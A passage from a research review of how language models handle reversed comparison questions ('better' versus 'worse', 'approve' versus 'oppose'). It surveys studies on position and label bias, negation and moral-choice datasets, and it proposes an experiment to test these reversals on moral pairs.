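Song and colleagues found that the negative question gave more accurate answers. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the reverse for questions about size. They asked ten open models to compare pairs of things by a numerical property, such as the height of buildings, the length of rivers or the hotness of peppers. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

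For each pair, three prompts asked for the larger item and three for the smaller one, and each prompt was used with the items in both orders. The models answered with a name instead of a letter, so label bias couldn't affect the results. Accuracy was generally lower when the question asked for the smaller item. The gap shrank as models got larger, and for Qwen3-32B it was negligible.

This gap in accuracy equals the excess share. If X is the taller of two buildings, accuracy is c on "which is taller" and 1 − r on "which is shorter", and the difference is c + r − 1. If a model answers the first question correctly 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time, the excess share of the taller building is 0.10. The gap therefore means that most of the models named the larger item too often across the two questions.

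The negligible gap for Qwen3-32B is encouraging, but it is an average over many pairs, so the model could still answer individual pairs inconsistently. For example, a model could be right about three quarters of the pairs on each question but make its mistakes on different pairs. It would have no gap in accuracy, but it would name the same building as both taller and shorter in half of the pairs. The excess would be +1 for some of these pairs and −1 for others, so it would average zero.

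Averaging accuracy over the two questions can also hide the problem. A model that had learned every height but named the taller building in answer to both would have an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The smallest models in the experiment did score barely above chance overall, although they had learned the numbers well enough to do better. Their main weakness seems to have been position bias. Order was the strongest of the superficial influences that Lehmann and colleagues measured, and Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Averaging over both orders keeps a constant position bias from creating a gap between "larger" and "smaller", but the bias still pulls both accuracies toward 50%, which leaves less room for a gap.

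Letting the three Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points across all prompts combined, but didn't make them reliable. In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers found many cases in which a model seemed to have already picked an answer and then produced numbers to support it.

### More and less

Comparative words can also affect answers without reversing the question. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 arithmetic problems for *More or Less Wrong*, each about two people doing something such as spending money or cleaning a house. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts were neutral, and others contained "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question such as "Did Person A spend more...?" or in a passing remark such as "Person A often spends more...".

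The researchers counted how often a model gave a certain answer when that answer was wrong. With neutral wording at the start of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered "more" in 26% of the problems where that was wrong, and Qwen2.5-3B did so in 93%. Adding one of the three words generally shifted wrong answers toward that word in the six GPT, Claude and Qwen models. The larger model in each family was usually less affected.

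Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception. It wrongly answered "more" in 58% of the relevant problems when the prompt ended with a remark containing "less", compared with 25% when the remark contained "more". This is possibly because the remarks, like the example above, were about Person A, while the answer was about Person B. A remark that Person A usually spends less suggests that Person B spends more. Sonnet may have used this suggestion to choose its answer, whereas the other models may have repeated the word in the remark.

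The models also mixed up who was being compared with whom in the same way when they had to give their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format. A model would often do the arithmetic correctly and conclude that Person A spends less than Person B, then submit "less" when the question was about Person B and the correct answer was "more". Shafiei and colleagues count this as an error, which it is for a three-way answer, although the model's underlying judgment was right. Free-form reasoning worked better and brought most of the error rates below 30%, but the words still had some influence.

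These results suggest that comparisons of "better" and "worse" prompts should also control for how often the word appears. A prompt that repeats "worse" in the instructions and the question might produce different answers from one that uses it once, even though the task is the same.

### The word "not" in newer models

The models in all of these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, along with six open ones. They studied negation, a related change of wording, rather than the better/worse swap. They inserted "not" or a similar expression into factual, logical and visual questions, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Then they looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly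 in the original form, so the model should have changed its answer each time.

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across all eight models. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another answer of the right type, such as a different city, so they weren't simply confused by the sentence.

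In the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that repetition was more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer. We would expect the opposite from a small bias that matters only when two options are nearly tied. If the same is true of "worse", that is another reason to include pairs with an obvious answer in a test.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would mishandle "worse", because "Which is worse?" is an ordinary question with two possible answers. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question with countless correct answers, and a model could treat the "not" as a typo. Still, the experiment shows that recent models can miss a word that reverses a question, so the near-zero gap for Qwen3-32B on "larger" and "smaller" may not hold for newer models or other wordings.

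### What carries over to moral pairs

Steady answers to "which is better" don't guarantee matching answers to "which is worse", and this is the finding most likely to carry over to moral comparisons. When asked which summary was worse, Llama-3-8B failed to reverse many preferences that it had held in both orders, and training it only on "better" questions didn't help. That failure doesn't depend on the subject being summaries, so a researcher who has shown that a model's moral preferences are stable across orders and repeated runs still has to test the reversed question.

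These error rates don't predict how a model would do on a moral comparison, such as one involving a teacher and a cheating student, because they can differ greatly even between two ways of judging texts. Phi-3-mini reversed its choice correctly in 75.1% of comparisons between summaries but only 39.4% of comparisons between search results, although the prompts had nearly the same structure.

Liu and colleagues' reversal scores don't support the idea that reversal gets harder as questions become more contested, which would make moral pairs worse than factual ones. They report that models were more consistent about the order of events, and they credit the objectivity of that task. But the average reversal score was 72% for events, about the same as for the coherence of summaries (71%) and lower than for search results (78%). The summary task is the closest of these to a moral comparison because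 it uses the words "better" and "worse" and its judgments are open to dispute. Models agreed with human annotators in only 58% to 74% of the summary comparisons.

A moral pair usually has no answer key. If a model's answers make the Nile both longer and shorter than the Danube, we know that "shorter" is wrong. But when reporting the student comes out as both better and worse, we know only that the answers conflict. We can't tell which one reflects the model's view, or whether it has one. The best available substitute for a key is to use pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the landlord's gas leak and the applicant's exaggeration.

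For the same reason, Goal-Reversed Prompting isn't a reliable way to improve moral judgments. One explanation Song and colleagues offer for their gains is that a judge can settle a comparison by finding a single clear flaw. That works for a math problem, where one wrong step can make an answer incorrect, but an action can have a serious drawback and still be the better of the two. A model that looked for flaws whenever it read "worse" would tend to name the enriched option as worse, even if it considered that option better overall.

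Factual comparisons are a useful control in a moral experiment. A researcher can put "Which building is shorter?" into the same template as the moral question, with the same instructions, answer letters and option orders. If the model also fails on the factual question, its moral mismatches may have nothing to do with morality. If it reliably reverses its answers about buildings but not about moral pairs, a general inability to handle reversed questions is a much less likely explanation.

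## What moral choice data sets ask and which reversals they test

Researchers have published thousands of moral pairs since 2020 and tested dozens of language models on them. Any of these collections could be used to compare models' answers to "which is better" and "which is worse". So far, researchers have mostly varied the order of the options, the labels and the form of the question, without switching between "better" and "worse".

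### Which way each question points

MoralChoice (Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) asks the model what it would do or which action it prefers. *Right vs. Right* asks the model to advise someone else. Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), which draws on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, asks which action is less ethical. Utility Engineering (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asks models which of two outcomes they prefer. The table gives original wordings in quotation marks and paraphrases the other two.

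| Collection | Question | Polarity | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | "Which of the following would you do?" | Positive | A choice |
| MoralChoice, yes/no form | "Do you prefer [action 1] over [action 2]?" | Positive | A preference |
| *Right vs. Right* | "which action would you recommend the agent take?" | Positive | Advice |
| Utility Engineering | Which outcome do you prefer? | Positive | A preference between outcomes |
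| Scruples | Which action is less ethical? | Negative | A moral judgment |
| Wasson and colleagues | "Choose the situation you think is morally worse." | Negative | A moral judgment |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | "Which person should be sacrificed?" | Negative | A verdict on what should happen |

The positive questions are about what the model would do, prefer or recommend, and none of them is "Which action is morally better?" The only two questions that explicitly call for a moral judgment are negative. Comparing a positive result from one collection with a negative result from another therefore changes the kind of judgment requested as well as the direction of the question.

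A model might choose reporting a cheating student when asked what it would do, and choose reporting again when asked which action is less ethical. It may have mishandled the words "less ethical", or its answers about what it would do may differ from its answers about what is right. Using the word "sacrifice" in a question adds another difference, because it suggests causing a death. A test of the reversal alone must keep the same pairs and the same kind of judgment, and change only whether the question asks for the better or the worse option.

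### MoralChoice and its six prompts

Scherrer and colleagues built MoralChoice around ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not deceiving people and doing one's duty. In each of its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action follows a rule and the other breaks it and is clearly less favorable. For example, a driver either slows down for a pedestrian or accelerates and hits him. GPT-4 wrote these scenarios, and three human annotators judged whether the rule-following action was clearly preferable. They were unanimous in 90% of cases.

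Each of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios offers two actions that are both open to objection. In one, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her die; you either refuse or assist. An older OpenAI model generated scenarios of this kind from examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to the models in three forms. The model answers "A" or "B", repeats the text of its chosen action, or answers yes or no when asked if it prefers one action over the other. Each form is used with the two actions in both orders, which makes six prompts per scenario.

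The yes/no form comes closest to reversing polarity, because a consistent model must change its answer when the two actions swap places. But the question contains no negative word, so a model can pass by tracking which action comes before "over" and still fail when asked which action is "worse".

Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, call a model certain if it keeps giving the same answer to the same prompt, and consistent if its answers agree across the six prompts. They take a model that is both to understand the question consistently and have a fixed opinion. A model that is certain but inconsistent may be responding to something other than meaning, such as which option comes first.

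This is a sensible way to read six prompts that all ask for the preferred action. But the scheme's best description, certain and consistent, would also fit a model that treated every moral comparison as a request for the better action, and so named the same action when asked which was worse.

In one of the clear scenarios, a basketball player can pretend that an opponent fouled him. Annotators favored playing fairly, but 11 of the 28 models chose the fake foul. Shi and Scherrer suspect that the training text contains many examples of people doing this. Agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a model has a strong preference, so a researcher should confirm that it has one before using a clear scenario as a control to check whether it responds correctly to "worse".

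### Swapping order and labels

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues gave the MoralChoice scenarios to twelve models and applied the three swaps described at the start of this report, which exchange the texts under fixed letters, the letters alone, or whole lines. A consistent model names the same action before and after each swap. The average consistency score was 84.8% for clear scenarios and 60.7% for ambiguous ones.

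To interpret these numbers, it helps to work out what various habits would score.

| How the model answers | Texts swapped | Letters swapped | Whole lines swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the content of the actions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "A" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Always the top option | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Arbitrarily | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An average of 60.7% is not far above the 50% that arbitrary answers would get. If a typical model judged some scenarios by content and answered "A" in the rest, these scores would mean that it judged about 41% of the ambiguous scenarios and 77% of the clear ones by content. If its other answers were arbitrary, the figures would be 21% and 70%. These estimates treat the published scores as plain averages over the three swaps, but Zhou and colleagues also adjust scores for the two biases, using a correction whose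 strength they chose themselves. The researchers took each model's most probable answer or set its randomness to zero, so random sampling explains little of the inconsistency.

Some models clearly showed one of the patterns in the table. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "B" in the ambiguous scenarios, and its score was almost 80 points higher when whole lines moved than when only the letters did. GPT-3.5-turbo's consistency depended strongly on which letters were used. Relabeling the options "C" and "D" raised it from 53.9% to 68.8% in ambiguous scenarios but lowered it from 78.3% to 43.0% in clear ones. When the researchers removed the letters and had the model repeat the chosen text, its consistency was 71.6% in ambiguous scenarios and 96.9% in clear ones.

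The drop to 43.0% is striking because the scenarios include choices as easy as whether to hit a pedestrian. The model could identify the right action when the options had no letters, so the labels "C" and "D" caused the drop. An experiment on "better" and "worse" could easily guard against this by having the model repeat the text of its choice.

Higher consistency on clear scenarios fits position and label biases, whereas polarity blindness should produce more mismatches on those scenarios. Zhou and colleagues could not observe such mismatches because their three swaps all keep the question "Which of the following would you do?"

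### Changing the form of the question

*Right vs. Right* (December 2024) tests 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas. Two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote the dilemmas around four conflicts: truth versus loyalty, individual versus community, short term versus long term, and justice versus mercy. The teacher's decision about the cheating student would fit under justice versus mercy.

The researchers asked the models a direct question and a yes/no question, each in both orders. In the printed yes/no prompt, they asked whether the model recommends "Action A" rather than "Action B", not which is better, so all four prompts call for a recommendation.

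| Model | Same action in both orders of the direct question | Same action across all four prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 82.7% | 13.4 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.7% | 77.7% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.3% | 75.3% | 21.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 68.7% | 26.1 points |

The last column gives the share of dilemmas in which the model recommended the same action whichever action was listed first, but contradicted that recommendation in at least one yes/no answer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet this happened in about 230 of the 1,730 dilemmas. A tendency to say yes could explain these contradictions, as could a failure to follow "rather than".

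Either way, a model's stability under one change of prompt poorly predicted its stability under another. Qwen2-72B scored highest of the four models for order but only third highest across all prompts. This is the best reason in the 2024 work to doubt that a model whose moral answers don't change with order will also give complementary answers to "which is worse" and "which is better". The result applies only by analogy, though, because no prompt in the study has negative polarity. The models in both 2024 studies are also several generations old, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

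To describe the models' values, the researchers then kept only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice on all four prompts, and dropped the less consistent models. In the remaining cases, the models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time and long-term interests over short-term ones 83.69% of the time. This filter removes answers that depend on order or on the yes/no form, but not those that would change if the question asked which option is worse. The remaining dilemmas would make good test cases for polarity blindness, because the model probably has a strong preference in them.

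The direction of a comparison can easily get lost, even without a negative question. *Right vs. Right* reports in its results section that models chose mercy over justice in 68.49% of cases, but its summary gives the same number as the share favoring justice. The text doesn't show which is correct, so a reader can't tell how these models lean on cases like the teacher's.

### Ranking wrongs by how bad they are

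By 2026 researchers had moved from testing single flips to testing whole rankings. Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates care for others' physical well-being. In another, a US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product, which violates loyalty. The researchers sorted the wrongs into six blocks by severity and paired every principle with every other within each block, giving 126 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders to five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

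Testing five models on six blocks in two orders gave 60 sets of answers. In 36 of them, the options the model favored fit a single ranking of the seven principles. In only 8 of those 36, the model also gave the favored option at least 90% probability in every pair. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where no ranking existed, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. GPT-5.2 did best and was stable in three of its six blocks.

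In Grok's fourth block, violations of physical care fell from most wrong to second least wrong when the order changed, and most of the ranking turned upside down with them. A strong position bias would do exactly this. If the pairs follow a fixed list of principles, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list in one order and its exact reverse in the other. (The prompt always numbers the top situation "1", so the design can't separate a preference for the top place from a preference for the number.)

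When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the blocks and orders, four of the five models had a single ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. Human raters had also judged the physical-care examples more severe than the loyalty examples in every block, so the models may have agreed with people because they ranked the examples by severity, without ranking the principles at all.

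A ranking built from stances, which average over "better" and "worse", could likewise be one that the model shows under neither wording.

The negative wording suits these situations, because the prompt introduces each as one "that people might think is morally wrong". But Wasson and colleagues did not ask which situation was less wrong or morally better, so their study shows how answers to "worse" depend on order, but not whether those answers are consistent with answers to "better".

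### Whom to sacrifice

The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected people's views on whom a runaway self-driving car should hit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* takes 50 of its characters, such as an executive, an athlete or a pregnant woman, and has seven open models choose between every pair. The researchers varied the wording and the order, and replaced fixed labels with random letters. In every version, the model picks the person to sacrifice rather than the person to save, according to the appendix on the prompts.

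The researchers tested whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the answers. If it could, the models' choices would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that picks A over B at least half of the time, and B over C at least half of the time, must pick A over C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. Every question has the same polarity, so this cycle can't be an artifact of mixing "better" and "worse" questions.

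The researchers propose that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Gemma 4 31B's answers required only one ranking, which favors children and pregnant women. Human answers required about three. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma's, while another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives instead. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was 4.89 rankings, but the method allowed at most five and did not reliably recover five in the researchers' own simulations, so the estimate shows little more than that there are many.

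Two findings count against reading these rankings as sets of values. First, the same method found several rankings for some models when they were asked which of two cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in the United States under some rankings and forty-first under another, which reflects confusion rather than different values. Second, Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether any mixture of rankings could reproduce a model's answers, and found one in only 13 of their 60 sets. Their result is compatible with the sacrifice study, which used different models and a looser test. Wasson and colleagues required an almost exact fit, while in the sacrifice study a mixture only had to predict unseen answers better than a single ranking did. Still, the case for several value systems inside one model is weaker than the case against a single ranking.

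#### Why one polarity can't reveal a misreading

The sacrifice study allows for models that sometimes give up and pick at random. If the model's ranking would select a person with probability s, and the model tosses a coin in a fraction α of comparisons, the share of answers naming that person is

α/2 + (1 − α)s.

Now suppose that the model never tosses a coin but reads "sacrifice" as "save" in a fraction q of comparisons. As with an overlooked "worse", the share is then

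q + (1 − 2q)s.

The two expressions are identical when α = 2q. For example, a model that picks at random in 20% of comparisons gives each answer as often as one that misreads the question in 10% of them. We can distinguish the two models by asking the opposite question, but not by collecting more data on whom to sacrifice. In the table, s is 0.9, and the misreading model misreads only questions that use the word "sacrifice".

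| Model | Names the person to sacrifice | Names the person to save | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random in 20% of comparisons | 82% | 18% | 0 |
| Misreads "sacrifice" in 10% of comparisons | 82% | 10% | −0.08 |

The same algebra applies to "morally worse". If a data set asks only "which is worse" or only "which is better", a model that seems mildly uncertain about two wrongs may have a firm judgment and occasionally misread the question.

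### Training a model to be consistent

Developers might try to train away the trouble that order causes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did so almost by accident in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, while trying to improve the moral judgment of a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and had the model argue each one from an assigned ethical theory. It wrote eight answers per prompt. The same model then compared the answers two at a time, in both orders, and the arguments it judged better earned a higher reward. When its verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

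After training, the researchers tested the model on the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. Reversing the options had changed its choice in 14.3% of them before training and did so in 6.6% afterward. Its moral judgment didn't improve on their other tests:

- When the researchers presented everyday conflicts from both people's points of view, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.
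- It accepted the user's framing of a problem without question in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%. A larger model that graded the same replies found far higher rates, but also an increase.
- It picked the right moral for a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

The test with two storytellers is also a reversal. It changes the narrator of a quarrel but keeps the polarity of the question the same. A judge with a settled view of the quarrel should tell one party that he was in the wrong and the other that she wasn't. The trained model failed this test almost as often as before, so the narrator, though morally irrelevant, still affected its judgments even when order no longer mattered much in another task.

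Training made the model's moral verdicts less sensitive to order, but this gain did not extend to judging arguments. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model compare arguments written by people, its verdicts changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9%. If consistency under a simple swap doesn't carry over from one task to the next, there is little reason to assume that it carries over from "better" to "worse".

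Four worked examples in the prompt also reduced order flips to 2.1% without any training, although the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. These results come from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once, but they are a reason to be careful about using complementary answers as a target. Liu and colleagues were able to train a model to reverse its judgments of summaries. A developer could presumably do the same for moral pairs, and the model would then pass the test whether or not its judgments were good.

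De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues report consistency on MoralChoice under a change of order, but their main results include no question with the opposite polarity.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model both which of two actions is morally better and which is morally worse, about the same pairs and with order and labels balanced. Huang's questions about approving and opposing are close to this, but they concern a single proposal rather than a pair of actions. How often current models give mismatched answers to "better" and "worse" on moral pairs is therefore unknown, and none of the percentages in this section is an estimate of it.

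Existing data suggest that the four models whose average answers Wasson and colleagues could rank probably did not consistently misread "morally worse". If they had taken the phrase to mean "morally better", they would have put disloyalty at the top of the list and physical harm at the bottom, unless their values are the reverse of most people's. But the ranking would stay the same even with a good deal of misreading, because the worse action still gets the majority as long as a model misreads the phrase in fewer than half of its answers.

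The limit is tighter for GPT-5.2. In 6 of its 12 sets, it gave one answer at least 90% probability in every pair. Random misreading in more than 10% of answers would have pulled those probabilities below 90%. A habit of answering "1" could also produce such lopsided answers, so the argument works only for sets whose ranking stays the same when the order changes. The argument also doesn't cover how GPT-5.2 handles "better".

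MoralChoice already contains most of what the missing experiment needs. In every scenario, one action follows a given rule, so a researcher can choose that action as X before seeing the answers. In the clear scenarios, polarity blindness would show up as a positive excess share for the action the model favors. In the ambiguous ones, there are objections to both actions, so it is natural to ask which is worse. The dilemmas in *Right vs. Right* are less suitable because they presume that both actions are right, and a model might reasonably take "worse" to mean something other than "less good". However, they include a good and a bad consequence for each action. Stating both consequences for one action and neither for the other would make the first an enriched option.

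The experiment would also need only about 109,000 calls, less than a tenth of the number Huang made. Asking two questions about all 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios, in two orders and with two labelings, takes 10,936 prompts, and each prompt would be run ten times. Adding the original question, "Which of the following would you do?", would raise the total by half and show whether a mismatch between two published studies comes from the word "worse" or from the difference between judging an action and choosing it.

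## Moral proposals worded for and against

The closest moral evidence to the missing experiment comes from studies in which a model judges one action at a time instead of comparing two. In the case of the cheating student, the model would say whether it approves of reporting him and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes reporting him. A model that approves should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

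Judging a proposal worded for and against is a different task from choosing the better or worse of two actions. The answers are words such as "yes" and "no", and a model can favor one of those words just as it can favor the letter "A". Someone who neither approves of the report nor opposes it can also honestly answer no to both questions, whereas anyone who ranks one action above the other has an answer to "which is worse".

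Still, these questions ask for a moral judgment and reverse its direction by changing a word or two, which questions in moral choice data sets rarely do. Researchers have also put them to recent models on a very large scale. But the results concern a related change of wording, not the swap between "better" and "worse".

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) described the problem in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Huang, they found that models too often answered yes to both questions or no to both when asked whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. The models did so consistently when the researchers repeated the questions, and they were far more sensitive to wording than people were. Cheung and colleagues called this a yes-no bias.

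### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. Four of the models were small open ones with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the other twelve were commercial, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Each dilemma had two statements, one that "They should" do a certain thing and one that "They should not" do it. Each model responded to each statement 30 times by agreeing or disagreeing.

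To compare the two wordings, Elkins and Chun count a response as endorsing the action if the model agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". By this binary measure, the four small models endorsed the action in 24% of affirmative cases and 77% of negated ones, which means they disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Counted as endorsement |
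|---|---|---|---|
| "They should do it" | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| "They should not do it" | 23% | 77% | 77% |

The small models disagreed with each statement about three quarters of the time. The 53-point swing comes entirely from the scoring rule, which counts "disagree" against the action in one row and in favor of it in the other. Average support for the action across the two rows is 50.5%, a stance of 0.01. As a group, the models leaned neither way, though they may have had clear preferences in some dilemmas that canceled out across the set.

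A model might disagree with both statements because it favors the word "disagree", because it overlooks "not" and rejects the same proposal twice, or because neither statement accurately describes its view.

Someone who thinks an action is optional can consistently reject both the statement that it should be done and the statement that it should not. For example, a doctor who rejects the statement "The hospital should not override a patient's refusal of treatment" is saying only that the hospital is permitted to override the refusal, not that it should.

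#### What the human coders found

To check what the responses meant, Elkins and Chun had people sort a sample of them into five categories, which allowed for permission and abstention. The binary measure had overcounted genuine endorsement by 38%. If that error were the same under both wordings, genuine endorsement would be about 17% and 56% instead of 24% and 77%, and the gap would shrink from 53 points to 38. The real correction is probably less even, because Elkins and Chun report that the errors are concentrated in the cases that matter most for claims of instability.

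The models also seem to have rarely considered the action optional, since only one of 198 coded responses called it permissible. Elkins and Chun conclude that the instability is real but smaller than the binary measure suggests. However, a model with no settled view might reject both statements because neither "agree" nor "disagree" lets it abstain.

In 13% of the coded responses, the reasoning contradicted the model's own stated decision. The error in those cases may have come after the judgment, when the model had to express it as "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun also tried using a language model to code the responses and found that it couldn't replace human coders, because it classified abstentions and hedged answers as verdicts for or against.

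#### Larger models and longer statements

The commercial models were mostly steadier than the small ones, but several still shifted substantially. Agreement between models fell from 73% for "should" to 59% for "should not", so comparisons between models also depend on the wording.

Removing the randomness from the models' answers didn't reduce their sensitivity to wording, so random sampling doesn't seem to be the cause. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive than the version that doesn't. Business and financial dilemmas produced nearly twice the sensitivity of medical ones, but there were only two dilemmas in each area, so the difference could easily reflect the particular stories.

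Elkins and Chun also used longer statements that mention a goal, such as "They should not [pursue the goal] if it means they must [take the action]." The small models disagreed with these every time, which gives an endorsement rate of 100%. This is higher than the 77%, but it is weaker evidence about polarity because the longer statements add a goal and a condition as well as a "not", and a model could be responding to any of them.

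### Separating the word, the place and the verdict

The small models' answers don't show whether the models favored a word or misunderstood the question. Huang designed an experiment to separate such causes, using 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials about subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. All but one kept the original text. Between June and August 2026, Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

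The basic question asks "Do you APPROVE" of the action, and the reversed question replaces only that verb with "OPPOSE". If a model's answers are complementary, its shares of yes answers to the two questions add up to 100%. Huang measures bias as the sum of these shares minus 100%. This is calculated like the excess share, but with "yes" in place of an action, and it ranges from −1 for a model that always answers no to +1 for one that always answers yes.

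If half of the prompts ask for "yes or no" and the rest ask for "no or yes", the arithmetic given earlier for crossed questions splits this bias into a part due to position and a part that stays with the answer word. But "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, so Huang separated the two by replacing the words with letters and varying which letter stood for yes. Here is how three respondents would answer about the cheating student.

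| Question about reporting | Letters | Approves of reporting | Always answers "A" | Always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Do you approve? | A = no, B = yes | B | A | B |
| Do you oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Do you oppose? | A = no, B = yes | A | A | B |

The last column shows pure *verdict attachment*. This respondent answers both that it approves of reporting the student and that it opposes reporting him, using whichever letter stands for that answer. Balancing the letters removes label bias but not this pattern. The full design also varies which answer comes first, so a position effect can't be mistaken for any of the three.

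#### Two models with opposite problems

The results for three models without reasoning show how different the causes can be. In the table, a negative number means a pull toward "no" or toward the answer listed last, and a positive verdict attachment means a pull toward affirming.

| Model | Apparent bias with "yes" first | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment with letters |
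|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Putting "no" first would lower that to about 75%, because the model also favored the last answer. When letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", the model had no clear tendency to affirm or deny, but it chose "B" about 70% of the time.

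These figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable than they look, because many of its replies didn't contain a readable answer and Huang compares only complete sets of matching questions. That left 43% of the planned sets for the yes/no test and only 11 of the 18 dilemmas for the test with letters. The pull toward "no" is too large for the missing answers to explain easily, but its exact size is uncertain.

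When answering with letters, GPT-5.6-Luna affirmed whatever the question proposed about 71% of the time, where complementary answers would give 50%. The 95% interval for its verdict attachment is +0.27 to +0.58. The effect also appeared with other symbols and at every level of reasoning, with values between +0.16 and +0.42. An ordinary test would not detect it, because the model's yes and no answers are almost balanced and its apparent bias of −0.08 could be zero.

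Huang interprets the yes/no test as hiding Luna's verdict attachment. Luna affirmed only about 48% of the time in that test, so something would have to cancel the attachment, such as a pull toward the word "no" of about the same strength. Alternatively, Luna may lean toward affirming only when a symbol stands for the answer, in which case the yes/no test would involve no attachment to hide.

Most of the other configurations were biased. All 23 had at least one component whose interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after a correction for the number of tests and a minimum effect size requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled Luna, with verdict attachment of +0.26 without reasoning and +0.32 at a low reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 had several biases without reasoning, but all were small at its maximum reasoning setting.

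Reasoning reduced the bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70. For Luna, the apparent bias hardly changed between no reasoning and high reasoning (−0.08 and −0.09), but verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Looking only at yes and no answers would miss this change. At the low reasoning setting, Luna produced no reasoning in about 60% of its answers.

### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

All of this assumes that a model that doesn't approve of an action should say it opposes the action. Huang calls the two verbs *intended* complements and acknowledges that forced yes/no answers can't fully distinguish inconsistency from neutrality, or from an unusual understanding of the question. If a model approves only of actions it finds clearly good and opposes only those it finds clearly bad, it can answer no to both questions about the actions in between without contradicting itself.

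Neutrality doesn't explain Luna's answers, since a neutral respondent has no reason to affirm both proposals. It is a possible but unconvincing explanation for Sonnet 4.5's noes. A model that answered no because it was neutral should have kept giving the negative answer when letters replaced the words, but Sonnet 4.5's tendency to do so disappeared. By Huang's measure, GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and Sonnet 4.5 on all 18, yet the pull of the answer word was −0.03 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5. Being undecided therefore isn't enough to produce a long run of noes.

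#### Asking about the other action instead

Huang also used Cheung and colleagues' method of reversing the question, which pairs questions about complementary actions. Yes to one question meant accepting the sacrifice, and yes to the other meant following the rule. In the teacher's case, the questions might be "Would you report the student?" and "Would you deal with him privately?", neither of which contains a negative word. Huang repeated all the yes/no and letter tests in this form on the three models in the table above.

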